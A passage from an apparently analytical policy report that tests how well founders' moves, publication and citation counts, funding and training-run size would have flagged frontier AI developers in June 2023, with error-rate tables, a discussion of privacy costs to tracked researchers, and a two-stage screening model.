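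Founders' moves should remain informative for longer than hiring numbers. Investors gave Sutskever billions of dollars before there was a product, and they are unlikely to do that for an unknown person with access to a coding agent. Heavy use of agents could also become an indicator. The company selling them knows how much each customer spends, just as a cloud company knows who rents its chips. A developer that ran open models on its own hardware would leave no such record.

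### The cost to the people being watched

A government that tracked researchers' careers would collect information about thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Removing their names wouldn't protect them. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) shows that the skills and location on a public profile can be enough to single out one user. Officials might also be tempted to predict who will leave, because Bloom and colleagues found that people edit the past jobs on their profiles more often as they prepare to change employer. Such predictions would be intrusive and also poor, because even at its peak the rate of these edits among people who moved was only 2.5%, compared with 1.2% a year before they left.

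Research funders and universities already check researchers against government lists of suspect organisations, and a false match can delay a grant or start an investigation into a relationship that never existed. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes a review of about 2.5 million affiliation entries linked to 192 listed organisations. The review found that 6,191 entries, about a quarter of 1%, belonged to other organisations. For example, OpenAlex's catalogue had linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organisation on the US Entity List because their names were similar.

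Chinese researchers would probably bear more of this burden because their names are the hardest to tell apart. The Carnegie Endowment notes that they are also among the largest contributors to advanced AI research at American companies and universities. If they thought changing jobs would attract official attention, some might delete their profiles, which would make the data worse, and others might leave the country.

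Most of the useful warnings didn't require profile data. OpenAI announced Amodei's departure itself, and the press reported Sutskever's within hours. A regulator could find new companies through funding announcements, company registrations and job advertisements, and look up the founders' careers only when a company seemed to be working on large models. This approach would miss a founder who left quietly and raised money in private, but profile data might well miss that person too.

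## Publications and citations as an indicator

Analysts can count papers as well as use them to trace researchers' careers. Bibliometrics, the study of research through publications and citations, is an attractive way to look for capable organisations because the data are cheap, public and available for countries where career profiles are scarce. A government could rank organisations by how many AI papers they publish, or how often other researchers cite those papers, and contact the ones at the top. In 2023, this method would have led it to contact IBM and Intel long before OpenAI.

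### What citations measure

Citations can identify a capable organisation only if they reflect the quality or influence of its research. Influential research must also correlate with the ability to build a frontier model, and the citations must appear before the model does. Researchers have studied the link between citations and quality at length, but have hardly tested whether citations predict who can build frontier AI.

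Some of the best evidence on quality comes from the Research Excellence Framework, in which expert panels grade the research of British universities. The grades help decide how public research money is divided, and the highest is four stars, for "world-leading" work. Using the 2014 grades, Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, compared the share of each university's papers in each field that received four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their subject and year.

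Citations matched peer reviewers' grades in the UK's Research Excellence Framework more closely for whole institutions than for single papers. An official report that compared the two paper by paper found weak correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. Traag and Waltman compared them by institution and found correlations above 0.8 in physics, chemistry, clinical medicine, public health and economics. A single paper may attract many or few citations for reasons unrelated to its quality, but these errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of papers. They cancel out much less for a new laboratory with five papers, where one paper with unusually many citations can determine the laboratory's score.

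Size can make two measures appear to agree more than they do. In mathematics, the total number of four-star papers had a correlation of 0.96 with the total number of highly cited ones, but the correlation between the two shares was only 0.39. Large departments have more of both kinds of paper. Traag and Waltman also invented two unrelated scores and multiplied both by the same varying size, and the results had a correlation as high as 0.7 to 0.8. Google has many papers, citations and chips, so a study of company totals could find that citations track computing power even if citations indicate only company size.

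The review panels judged the research in papers and weren't asked whether an organisation could build frontier AI, so agreement between citations and their grades doesn't show that ability. A department can earn four stars for a proof that needs no computer, and a team that keeps 10,000 chips working together for three months may have nothing it wants to publish. To test whether citations indicate capability, researchers would have to compare them with a list of capable organisations rather than with reviewers' grades.

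National and global totals suggest that the organisations publishing AI research are often not the ones building models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), universities produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' employers were known, and companies produced 11%. Of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, 87 came from companies alone and one from a university alone. A search for the organisations that publish the most AI research would therefore find mostly universities.

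### Errors in the affiliation data

To count an organisation's papers, an analyst first has to know which papers belong to it. OpenAlex assigns papers to institutions automatically, and its accuracy varies a lot. *OpenAlex* (2025), an evaluation of the catalogue, searched for papers from the French engineering school École des Ponts. The search found 93% of the school's output, but 24% of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions. This precision of 76% is far worse than OpenAlex's own review of organisations on government watch lists suggested.

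Missing affiliations are a bigger problem than wrong ones for finding an unknown organisation. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) examined 30 papers that were in OpenAlex but not in the other databases it compared. OpenAlex had assigned no institution to 80% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that OpenAlex's unusually wide coverage may be of little help where a regulator would most want it. AI papers are also affected. Stanford HAI could not determine the country of 39% of AI publications from 2024, and thinks a recent jump in that share probably reflects changes in the data rather than in the research.

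Paying for a commercial database would help somewhat. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found OpenAlex less precise than its commercial competitor Scopus for individual institutions. But when the researchers checked some of the published articles, they found errors in both databases, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) found similar errors in four databases, including Scopus. Some records had no affiliation, some left out an author's second employer, and some named the wrong institution.

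### A ranking of 23 companies

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), by researchers at Epoch AI, compares companies' papers and citations with the size of their training runs. It is the most useful test of publications as a guide to AI companies.

They first chose 25 companies by combining two scores for each candidate, one for its citations among the 100,000 most-cited AI papers and one for the number of notable AI systems it had built. They needed the second score because OpenAI had published too little to qualify on citations alone. They later dropped two companies that had made the list because of a single outlier. For the remaining 23, they collected all 66,175 AI or machine-learning papers in OpenAlex from January 2010 to the start of June 2023. They counted only the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the next three years, so that older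 papers wouldn't have an unfair advantage.

The table shows some of the results. The last column shows which companies were among the ten with the largest publicly announced training runs.

| Company | Rank by papers | Rank by citations | Among the ten largest trainers, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Google (without DeepMind) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| IBM | 3 | 4 | no |
| Huawei | 4 | 8 | yes |
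| Intel | 5 | 6 | no |
| Meta | 8 | 3 | yes |
| NEC | 13 | 17 | no |
| DeepMind | 14 | 5 | yes |
| Xerox | 17 | 20 | no |
| OpenAI | 23 | 15 | yes |
| Anthropic | not ranked | not ranked | yes |

Four of the ten companies with the most papers were also among the ten with the largest training runs, as were six of the ten with the most citations. OpenAI was not in the top ten for either papers or citations, although it had the largest known run, GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The totals for IBM, Intel, NEC and Xerox reflect decades of publishing computer science.

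Citations per author were a better guide because they adjust for size. OpenAI came first with 96 a year, followed by Meta. DeepMind had 47, SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. Cottier and colleagues found that Chinese companies other than SenseTime were well behind Google and Microsoft. However, a small group can score highly on this measure with one famous paper, so a search of thousands of organisations would turn up many university teams.

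The test was also easier than a real search, because Cottier and colleagues chose the companies partly for the AI systems they had built. A regulator looking for unknown developers would have to begin with everyone who publishes.

### How much repair OpenAI's record needed

OpenAlex had linked only 81 works to OpenAI, while a search for the company's name in the text of authors' affiliations found 236. If all of those were genuine, OpenAlex had failed to link about two-thirds of them. For DeepMind, the same comparison gave 801 and 1,182, a shortfall of about a third. Even the OpenAlex record for the well-known GPT-3 paper initially did not mention OpenAI.

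OpenAlex also credited some papers to the wrong organisation. The appendix to *Who is leading in AI?* describes how OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition paper with more than 18,000 citations. Ilya Sutskever, one of its authors, was working at OpenAI by 2017, but the original paper came from a university. OpenAlex also swapped two authors' employers, listing Sutskever under Google and Geoffrey Hinton under OpenAI.

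Cottier and colleagues removed the AlexNet reprint. They collected titles from OpenAI's website, matched them to the catalogue and added 82 works by hand. This raised OpenAI's total citations from about 13,000 to 20,000, which moved it up only one place. It also reduced the company's citations per author by 41%, because the additional papers brought in many more authors.

They could make these corrections because they already knew that OpenAI was important and that something was wrong. Nobody would have looked for 82 missing papers from a laboratory they had never heard of. Citation counts also depended on the database. Semantic Scholar listed 4.2 times as many citations for OpenAI's papers as OpenAlex did, but only 1.4 times as many for Xerox's. OpenAlex, which Cottier and colleagues used, may therefore have understated the newer company's citations much more than the older one's.

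### Why citations arrive late

Anthropic was too new to be ranked, but by mid-2023 it had trained Claude 2 with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which Cottier and colleagues thought would make it the third-largest training run to date. Their citation count for a paper Anthropic published in 2021, its first year, would not have been complete until the end of 2024, nine months after Claude 3 Opus was released.

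An analyst could count citations over a shorter period. When Cottier and colleagues counted only citations from the year of publication and the following year, the same five companies led in total citations. But a shorter period doesn't help much with a company that has just begun to publish, and its early citations are the most affected by chance and catalogue errors.

Citations can follow an organisation's fame instead of predicting it. A search based on them would have rated DeepSeek's staff more highly after the company became famous than before. In February 2025, Zegart and Johnston found that DeepSeek's authors had a median citation count of 249, compared with 338 for the researchers credited on OpenAI's o1. In the Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, DeepSeek's median was 681, an increase the update attributes partly to how quickly other researchers took up the company's 2025 work.

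The two medians cover different sets of authors, because the update includes many more people. The 31 people credited on every paper are a better comparison. Their median reached 1,200 in 2026, up from 501 according to the 2025 study or roughly 700 according to the update. That is an increase of between 70% and 140% in about 16 months, some of which may come from corrections to OpenAlex rather than new citations.

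Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press reports of an unknown young team had suggested, and the 31 core authors did have solid records. But a median of a few hundred citations wouldn't have distinguished DeepSeek from the many university groups with similar records.

### What leading laboratories no longer publish

Companies have also become less willing to publish the research that matters most to competitors. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to release papers, citing seven current and former staff (cited in The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The restrictions included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain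 AI edge*, 2025). The laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, said in a January 2026 interview that commercial pressure meant some work could no longer be shared "quite as openly" (Albergotti, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026).

Conference papers show a similar change, though less directly. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Companies may not be publishing fewer papers, however, because the conferences grew tenfold over the decade. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a smaller decline in the share of papers at top AI conferences that were funded by industry,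 from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. It also warns against concluding that companies have withdrawn from research.

Industry's share of the most-cited papers fell more sharply. Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 to industry, but only 6 of the 100 for 2024. The count appears to exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate. Even so, industry's share of these papers fell while its share of notable models was still rising, and a good indicator should have risen too.

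The papers companies still publish are often more open than before. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have generally documented their methods better than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now mainly publish work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, or that helps their reputation. If so, a company's papers may be good science but reveal little about its next model.

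DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed technical reports on models close to the frontier, while Safe Superintelligence would have scored zero on a count of publications for two years. Such a count therefore favours developers that choose to be open, regardless of what they can build.

### When the papers stop

An absence of papers may itself be a warning. The best-known example comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign journals for responses to the discovery and found almost nothing. Leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. He was right about the secrecy, since American physicists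 had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940. But Soviet spies had already reported on British work towards a bomb, so Stalin's government had better evidence than the missing papers.

Flyorov had unusually good conditions for drawing this conclusion. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, many of its leading researchers stopped publishing on it at about the same time, and the war gave them an obvious reason to stop. By contrast, the total number of AI publications rose 6% in 2024, to about 258,000, according to Stanford HAI. An analyst would have to look for individual organisations that had stopped publishing, either altogether or on a particular subject such as training methods.

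Many organisations stop for ordinary reasons. A company may close its research team, lose its main author or decide to protect a product. Small groups also have gaps by chance. If a group publishes *r* papers a year at random times, the probability that it publishes none in a period of *t* years is

$$P(\text{no papers}) = e^{-rt}$$

so a group averaging four papers a year has about a 13.5% chance of publishing nothing in a given six months. For a group averaging 12, the chance is only 0.25%.

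These probabilities have a large effect on precision. Suppose there are 1,000 organisations, 20 of them capable, and half of the capable ones publish nothing for six months to hide their work. If the other 980 average four papers a year, about 133 of them will also have a six-month gap by chance. The alarm will flag 10 capable organisations and 133 others, a precision of 7%. If the others average 12 papers a year, the alarm will flag only about 2 of them by mistake, and precision will rise to about 80%.

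The 80% figure is optimistic. Papers cluster around conference deadlines, so gaps are more common than the formula predicts, and the calculation leaves out every ordinary reason to stop publishing. A policy like DeepMind's six-month embargo could produce a gap without any change in the research. As more companies keep their work private for commercial reasons, a gap in publications will become even weaker evidence of a new frontier project.

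The alarm would also miss half of the capable organisations in the example, and it could never flag one that had not published before. A stop in publishing would be more informative if several researchers who had published on large training runs stopped together while their employer was acquiring thousands of chips, but the chips would already justify a letter from the regulator.

### Where publication data help

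Bibliometrics works best for large groups and broad questions. Stanford HAI's data show that China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%. The exact figures are uncertain because a large share of publications has no known country, but a government can still use such data to follow where research is growing and which subjects are attracting attention. The comparison of German institutions similarly found that OpenAlex and Scopus may rank institutions in much the same order, while exact counts for each institution are less dependable.

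Papers can also show where important methods came from. Cottier and colleagues identified 26 innovations behind large language models and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented models used. Counting each innovation once for every model that used it, Google had 55, OpenAI 19 and Meta 13. This comes closer to measuring useful knowledge than a citation count does, although deciding who invented a method requires judgement. It still doesn't identify who can build a frontier model. The Chinese company Zhuiyi appears in the results alongside Google and OpenAI because it introduced a widely used method for representing word order in a model, but it is on neither of the 2025 reference lists.

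A regulator looking for new developers would learn more from reading papers than from counting them. DeepSeek's first paper, in January 2024, described a model with 67 billion parameters and a dataset of 2 trillion tokens. Training the model on the full dataset once would have taken about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The V2 paper, in May, gave figures that imply about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. In June, DeepSeek reported that its new coding model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on programming tasks. Hardly anyone had cited these three papers by then, but an official who read them would have had good reason to contact the company, six months before V3.

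Language models can now do much of the work of screening AI papers, which are too numerous for any official to read in full. Coakley and colleagues had a model check each paper for items such as the hardware its authors used. The model scored above 90% against human judgements for six of nine items, on a measure that combines precision and the miss rate. A regulator could use the same method to look for descriptions of large clusters or long training runs, and have staff read only the flagged papers. Authors have also become much more likely to describe their hardware since 2019, particularly at NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, so there is more for such a search to find.

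## Comparing the four indicators on the same organisations

Nobody seems to have scored compute, money, researchers and publications on the same organisations at the same date, so the indicators' published error rates can't be compared. The original calculation below tests which organisations a regulator would have flagged on 1 June 2023, eleven weeks after the release of GPT-4, using only what was public by then. The flags are checked against the two reference lists from 2025. Every indicator missed at least a third of the developers on each list, and five of the 15 developers across the two lists were not flagged by any indicator.

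### The pool and the cut-offs

The pool has 40 organisations. It starts with the 23 companies in the publication ranking of *Who is leading in AI?*, counted as 22 because Google owned DeepMind. It adds Anthropic, the only one of the ten largest trainers missing from that ranking, and the eight remaining developers on the reference lists. Six more (Reka AI, 01.AI, Cohere, NexusFlow, AI21 Labs and Princeton University) come from a wider list of capable developers at the end of 2024. The last three are Apple, Adept and Character.AI, whose money or founders could produce a false positive.

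The cut-offs are as follows:

- **Publications:** the 22 companies in the ranking.
- **Training runs:** the companies with the ten largest announced runs. With DeepMind inside Google, these are Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Huawei, Yandex and Anthropic.
- **Money:** AI start-ups that had raised at least $100 million, and other companies that had spent at least $2 billion on research and development in their latest reported year.
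- **Founders:** Google, OpenAI and Meta, as the leading laboratories of the time, and any start-up that their senior people had founded since 2021.

The first two groups come directly from *Who is leading in AI?*. The money group has 24 members, identified from company accounts, funding announcements and press reports. Seven are start-ups (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Cohere and AI21 Labs). The other 17 are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, Adobe, Salesforce, Netflix, Uber, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The eight members of the founders group are Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, Adept, Character.AI and the three laboratories.

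Epoch AI's dataset on AI companies would have been a convenient source for the money group, but Epoch prefers to include companies whose models are near the frontier, so a funding test on those companies would look precise at any cut-off.

Two companies count as one organisation if one owned the other on 1 June 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore count separately. So do Twitter and xAI, although Elon Musk controlled both and xAI bought Twitter (by then called X) in 2025. Counting Twitter and xAI as one would give the publications indicator an extra success on each list, but only by luck, because Twitter's old papers are not evidence of xAI's ability to train a model.

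### Which developers each indicator flagged

The table covers the 15 developers on the two reference lists.

| Developer | Reference list | Publications | Training runs | Money | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | both | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | both | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | both | – | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | both | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | training compute | yes | yes | yes | yes |
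| NVIDIA | training compute | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Huawei | training compute | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Inflection | training compute | – | – | yes | yes |
| ByteDance | training compute | – | – | yes | – |
| Mistral | training compute | – | – | – | yes |
| Zhipu | training compute | – | – | – | – |
| Aramco | training compute | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | capability | yes | – | yes | – |
| DeepSeek | capability | – | – | – | – |
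| Moonshot | capability | – | – | – | – |

The next two tables give the error rates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Against the training-compute list from mid-2025, which has 12 developers, the results are:

| Indicator | Flagged | Of these, on the list | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 22 | 5 | 58% (32–81) | 61% (42–76) | 23% (10–43) | 12.5 months |
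| Training runs | 9 | 6 | 50% (25–75) | 11% (4–27) | 67% (35–88) | 12 months |
| Money | 24 | 8 | 33% (14–61) | 57% (39–73) | 33% (18–53) | about 12 months |
| Founders | 8 | 6 | 50% (25–75) | 7% (2–23) | 75% (41–93) | 8 months |

Against the capability list from November 2025, which has 7 developers:

| Indicator | Flagged | Of these, on the list | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Median lead time |
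|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 22 | 3 | 57% (25–84) | 58% (41–73) | 14% (5–33) | 13 months |
| Training runs | 9 | 3 | 57% (25–84) | 18% (9–34) | 33% (12–65) | 10 months |
| Money | 24 | 4 | 43% (16–75) | 61% (44–75) | 17% (7–36) | 11 months |
| Founders | 8 | 3 | 57% (25–84) | 15% (7–31) | 38% (14–69) | 10 months |

In the first table, lead time runs from 1 June 2023 to a developer's first model above 10^25 FLOP. In the second, it runs from the same date to the developer's first model scoring above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Both exclude OpenAI, which had already reached those levels. The lead times are minimums, because some of the flags would have appeared years earlier. They also can't show which indicator reacts first, because the test applies all four on the same day. Founders has the shortest median lead time in the first table because it flagged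 Inflection and Mistral, which both built a model above 10^25 FLOP within nine months.

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small numbers. For a share *p* observed in *n* organisations, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. The method treats the organisations as a random sample of similar ones, which they aren't, so the true uncertainty is larger.

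The miss rates are too uncertain to rank the indicators. On the first list, publications and training runs differ by only one developer, Anthropic. The difference in precision is clearer, since most of the companies flagged by training runs and founders on that list were correct matches, whereas publications and money mostly produced false positives such as Netflix and Adobe.

The publication ranking also had more chances to find the right organisations, because it flagged 22 against 9 for training runs. If the ranking is cut to the ten companies with the most papers, only Google, Meta and Huawei are also on the training-compute list, which gives a miss rate of 75% and a precision of 30%. Ranking by citations instead adds NVIDIA and improves these figures to 67% and 40%. *Who is leading in AI?* describes its own cutoff of 25 companies as somewhat arbitrary, because scores fall quickly after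 the first five and the rest are hard to tell apart.

Three of the founders indicator's six successes on the training-compute list are Google, OpenAI and Meta, the laboratories used to define the indicator. Without them, the indicator flagged five start-ups, of which three (Anthropic, Inflection and Mistral) made the list. Its precision is still 60%, but it missed six of the nine other developers on the list. Of the five start-ups, only Anthropic made the capability list.

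### Hindsight and the choice of pool

A regulator in June 2023 could not have drawn up this pool. It includes Moonshot and DeepSeek only because they later became capable, and it leaves out thousands of organisations that didn't. Leaving out the later successes would have been worse, because the comparison couldn't then have shown whether the indicators missed them.

The false-alarm rates are useful only for comparing indicators within this pool. The money indicator's precision also depends on the pool, because its cut-off is a fixed sum instead of a ranking. A real search would also flag every drug company and carmaker with a $2 billion research budget. If there were 100 of these, precision would fall from 33% to 6%.

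The cut-offs raise a similar problem. Setting them before counting stops people from adjusting them to improve the score, but anyone who chooses $100 million today already knows that Anthropic and Inflection had raised more. The miss rates also depend on the date. Mistral announced its first large funding round on 13 June 2023, and xAI introduced its founding team on 12 July. If the regulator had waited six weeks, the miss rate on the training-compute list would have been 25% for money and 42% for founders.

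The data may also reflect some hindsight. *Who is leading in AI?* chose the ten trainers by runs announced by 1 June 2023, but its chart of those runs includes Anthropic's Claude 2, which came out on 11 July. If Anthropic's earlier models were not enough to qualify it, training runs would miss 58% of the first list and 71% of the second. Without OpenAI, which got into the ranking only because of its AI systems, publications would miss 67% and 71% of the two lists, respectively.

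The publication data had a gap that particularly disadvantaged new companies. Microsoft Academic Graph, one of OpenAlex's main sources, stopped adding papers in May 2021, the month Anthropic introduced itself. As a result, *Who is leading in AI?* found fewer papers in OpenAlex for 2021 and especially 2022.

The training-compute list also favours the training-runs indicator, because four of the indicator's six successes (Google, Meta, OpenAI and NVIDIA) are among the seven chip-rich companies that Epoch AI searched most thoroughly. If Epoch's search overlooked five developers with no known hardware or announced runs, the indicator's true miss rate would be 11 in 17, or 65%, though its precision would stay the same. Epoch also maintains the database from which *Who is leading in AI?* took its training runs, so an error in Epoch's estimates could affect both the indicator and the list.

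The capability list is less exposed to this bias, and training runs did worse on it. But NVIDIA and Huawei count as false alarms on that list even though nobody had tested their models. Microsoft counts as a false alarm on both lists, although it could very probably have built a frontier model. Adding Microsoft to the training-compute list would raise the precision of training runs from 67% to 78%.

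### Predicting one year ahead instead of two

The reference lists date from two years or more after the imagined screening, but the definition of a capable organisation covers only about the following year. Some of the misses are therefore developers that no indicator should have flagged in June 2023, such as Moonshot, which was then only three months old.

GPT-4 is a better reference point for that period because it led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year. By 1 June 2024, only two other developers, Anthropic and Google, had models that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4. By the end of 2024, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek did too.

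*Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) gives a broader list, of 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives each indicator's miss rate on these lists, with its precision in brackets.

| Reference list | Members | Publications | Training runs | Money | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
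| Level with GPT-4 or better on Epoch's index, 1 June 2024 | 3 | 33% (9%) | 0% (33%) | 0% (13%) | 0% (38%) |
| The same, end of 2024 | 9 | 44% (23%) | 44% (56%) | 33% (25%) | 44% (63%) |
| Above GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, end of 2024 | 18 | 61% (32%) | 72% (56%) | 44% (42%) | 72% (63%) |

Over one year, the training-run, money and founder indicators missed none of the three developers. This is encouraging, but with so few developers, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 56%. The result also depends on ranking DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, below GPT-4. It scored 124.5 against GPT-4's 125.8, a difference well within the margin of error. If DeepSeek counted as level with GPT-4, each of the three indicators would have missed one developer in four.

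Seven months later, the same flags missed between a third and almost half of the developers. The indicators were still as accurate about June 2023, but more developers had caught up since, including several that barely existed then. Many of the later arrivals are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14), so a list made a few months later can include several more Chinese developers.

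Willison's list keeps the original GPT-4 as its standard while the field moves on. By December 2024 that model had fallen to around 70th place on Chatbot Arena, and beating it was no longer particularly notable. Princeton got onto the list by further training an open Google model, which takes far less computing than building one. Microsoft passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index with Phi-4, a small model that took 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of GPT-4's estimated total. Missing Princeton is hardly a flaw in an indicator based on large training runs, and a regulator interested in the frontier would not want to find it.

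The length of the forecast made more difference than any choice among the four indicators. This is a reason for a regulator to repeat the search at least once a year.

### Flagging on either indicator or on both

Since each indicator misses different developers, a regulator could combine two indicators. Flagging every organisation that either one identifies would reduce misses, while flagging only those that both identify would reduce false alarms.

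Suppose the first indicator has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the second has 30% and 10%. If their errors are independent, an either-or rule misses a capable organisation only when both indicators miss it:

$$0.20 \times 0.30 = 6\%$$

A both-and rule catches a capable organisation only when both indicators catch it, so its miss rate is

$$1 - (0.80 \times 0.70) = 44\%$$

The either-or rule produces more false alarms than the both-and rule. It wrongly flags an organisation if either indicator does, which gives a false alarm rate of 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%. The both-and rule wrongly flags an organisation only if both indicators do, so its rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

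In a pool of 1,000 organisations, 20 of them capable, the expected results are:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Capable and flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator alone | 20% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Second indicator alone | 30% | 10% | 14 | 98 | 13% |
| Either | 6% | 14.5% | 18.8 | 142 | 12% |
| Both | 44% | 0.5% | 11.2 | 4.9 | 70% |

Flagging organisations that meet either of the first two indicators, rather than the first alone, finds 2.8 more capable organisations but wrongly flags 93 others, or about 33 for each one found. That may be acceptable if the regulator's next step is to send a letter. Requiring both indicators produces a short, mostly correct list but misses almost half of the capable organisations.

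### Why the gains are smaller in practice

In practice, the indicators tend to fail on the same organisations. A rich company can buy chips, hire well-known researchers and publish papers, so it shows up on every indicator. An organisation that has a private backer and discloses little may not show up on any of them.

The correlation between two indicators' errors, written φ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and higher if they tend to occur together. If the miss rates are *a* and *b*, the share of capable organisations that both indicators miss is

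$$ab + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

and the same formula gives the share of other organisations that both wrongly flag. The table applies it to the example above. In the last row, the overlap is as large as it can be: every miss by the first indicator is also a miss by the second, and so is every false alarm.

| Correlation of errors | Either: miss rate | Either: precision | Both: miss rate | Both: precision |
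|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 12% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Largest possible | 20% | 14% | 30% | 22% |

Correlation removes most of the benefit of each rule. At a correlation of 0.5, the either-or rule misses 15% instead of 6%, not much better than the 20% the first indicator misses alone. The both-and rule loses more because the two indicators wrongly flag 37 organisations in common, up from 5. Its precision falls from 70% to 26%, about the same as the first indicator alone.

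In the mid-2023 results, the four indicators tended to miss the same developers. Flagging every organisation that met at least one indicator missed 25% of the training-compute list and 43% of the capability list. If the indicators' misses had been independent, it would have missed about 5% and 8%. The missed developers were xAI, Zhipu and Aramco on the training-compute list, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot on the capability list.

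Some pairs of indicators overlap more than others. On the training-compute list, the money indicator missed four developers, and the training-run indicator missed the same four plus two more. Adding training runs to money therefore identified no additional developers. The correlation between their misses was 0.71, the highest possible with those miss rates.

Training runs and founders made a better pair, with a correlation of 0.33. The founder indicator added Inflection and Mistral, which had the right people but no large run yet, while the training-run indicator added NVIDIA and Huawei. Flagging on either produced 13 names, 8 of them on the list. Flagging on money alone also found 8, but produced 24 names. On the capability list, the pair did no better than either indicator alone, because each found only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These correlations are rough because there are so few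 developers, but they suggest choosing a second indicator for the organisations it finds that the first one misses, even if its own error rates look mediocre.

Publications fail that test. Flagging organisations on money, training runs or founders gives 26 names. Adding publications brings in NEC, SenseTime, Naver, Xerox and Twitter, none of which is on either reference list or on Willison's. When Rahman and colleagues looked for large models in 2024, their searches of the scholarly literature likewise turned up none that other methods hadn't already found. A regulator can probably leave paper counts out of a first screen.

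### A wide screen, then a costlier check

A regulator doesn't have to accept the poor precision of an either-or rule or the high miss rate of a both-and rule. It can use the either-or rule to make a long list and then examine everyone on it more carefully. For two stages with independent errors, miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and false-alarm rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the overall rates are

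$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - (1-m_1)(1-m_2), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = f_1 f_2$$

The first stage should have a low miss rate, even if it flags many organisations by mistake, because the second stage can't recover an organisation that the first one missed. The second stage should have a low false-alarm rate.

For example, suppose that looking up an organisation in public records costs $200, and that a proper check of its chips and staff costs $20,000, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. These figures are invented. In the pool of 1,000, with 20 capable organisations, the regulator's options are:

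| Procedure | Organisations checked | Cost | Capable organisations found | Others still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everybody | 1,000 | $20 million | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Either-or screen, then check | 161 | $3.4 million | 17.9 | 2.8 | 86% |
| Both-and screen, then check | 16 | $0.5 million | 10.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

The either-or screen costs $2.9 million more than the both-and screen and finds about seven more capable organisations, at roughly $400,000 each. Checking every organisation costs another $16.6 million and finds only one more, and the final list is worse because the check wrongly flags more harmless organisations. With these numbers, most regulators would choose the either-or screen. A government with powers to inspect only 20 organisations a year might have to start with those that both indicators flag, then move on to those that only one flags.

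The second stage should use records from chip sellers and cloud companies instead of the press reports used in the first stage, so that the two stages' errors stay independent. Public estimates of who uses AI chips can't replace these records, since Epoch AI's estimates cover only five developers, all of them famous.

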